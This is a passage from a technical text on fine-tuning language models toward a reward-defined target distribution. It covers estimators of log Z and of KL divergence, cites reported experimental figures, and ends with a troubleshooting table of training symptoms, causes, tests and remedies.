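A good estimate of log Z and some target samples also let you measure the KL divergence in both directions. KL(p‖π_θ) is especially useful for finding dropped responses because it averages over the target. Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences on a task in which the model fills in missing text. PPO had a KL(π_θ‖p) of 19.4 and a KL(p‖π_θ) of 14.1, while distributional policy gradients, the forward-KL method, had 13.3 and 4.9. However, the comparison favors the forward-KL method because it trained on exact target samples in this task and PPO did not.

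### KL estimates from a few samples

Training programs often log KL(π_θ‖π_ref) to show how far the policy has moved from the reference. The usual estimate averages log π_θ − log π_ref over the policy's responses, and it can be negative even though the true divergence is never negative. When the policy in the running example reaches 4% accuracy, the true divergence is 0.008, but 72% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and the estimate from each of those groups is −0.02.

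Estimates of the distance to the target can be much worse. At the start, KL(p‖π_θ) is 2.39. With the weighted formula from the method that updates its proposal adaptively, and an accurate running average for Ẑ, the estimate is −1.37 from a group with no correct response and 22.1 from a group with one. If Ẑ is computed from the same group instead, a group with no correct response gives exactly zero, which would be right only if the policy had already reached the target.

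*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator for the divergence from the reference model. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the results. The standard estimator uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Both are right on average, but the new one is never negative and never has a higher variance than the standard one. It needs a sum over the vocabulary at each position, which takes little compute compared with running the models. If the first token of a response decided whether the answer would be correct, and nothing else had changed, the new estimator would give exactly 0.008 for every response in the 4% example.

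Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11, around a mean of 6.76, which is roughly the reduction you would get by doubling the number of samples. A popular alternative adds π_ref/π_θ − 1 to each log ratio, which also prevents negative values. In the same test, it gave a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few responses had enormous ratios.

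Using the new method for the gradient of the KL penalty also made training more consistent across five runs. But the method can't measure the distance to the reward-defined target, because the target's next-token probabilities are unknown. It also still depends on text sampled from the policy.

### Symptoms, causes, tests and remedies

A prompt's results may never change just by chance. Over nine visits with eight responses each, a prompt with a 2% pass rate has a 23% chance of producing no correct response, and one with a 0.1% pass rate has a 93% chance. The table lists this symptom and the other common ones.

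| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient spikes | A rare large weight, an extreme residual, or the log-partition network | Compare each spike with the largest weight and residual, and record the network's norm separately | Use a baseline, limit the residuals, or clip the policy and network gradients separately |
| One response dominates on visit after visit | The proposal rarely writes good responses, or the model term has grown with length or staleness | Split the log weight into its reward and model terms, and fit k on a larger batch | Improve the proposal or raise β in stages if the reward term is responsible; use fresher samples if the model term is |
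| log Z drifts | A rise may only reflect a better policy; a fall suggests lost responses; a jump suggests a changed target | Recompute log Ẑ from a stored batch, then compare it with a large reference batch | Restart running averages when the target changes, mix in the reference model if responses are missing, or replace a lagging learned term with the group mean |
| A prompt never moves | Its groups are all wrong or all correct, or clipping removes the useful responses | Draw a few hundred reference responses or try a stronger model, and count clipped responses | Use a better proposal or replay stored correct responses with a suitable loss; loosen the clipping if it is the cause |
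| The policy matches the target only where it has already sampled | The proposal has stopped producing some good responses | Score known good responses, and bound log Z from both sides if exact target samples are available | Mix the reference model into the proposal, or train on the missing responses with the trajectory balance loss |
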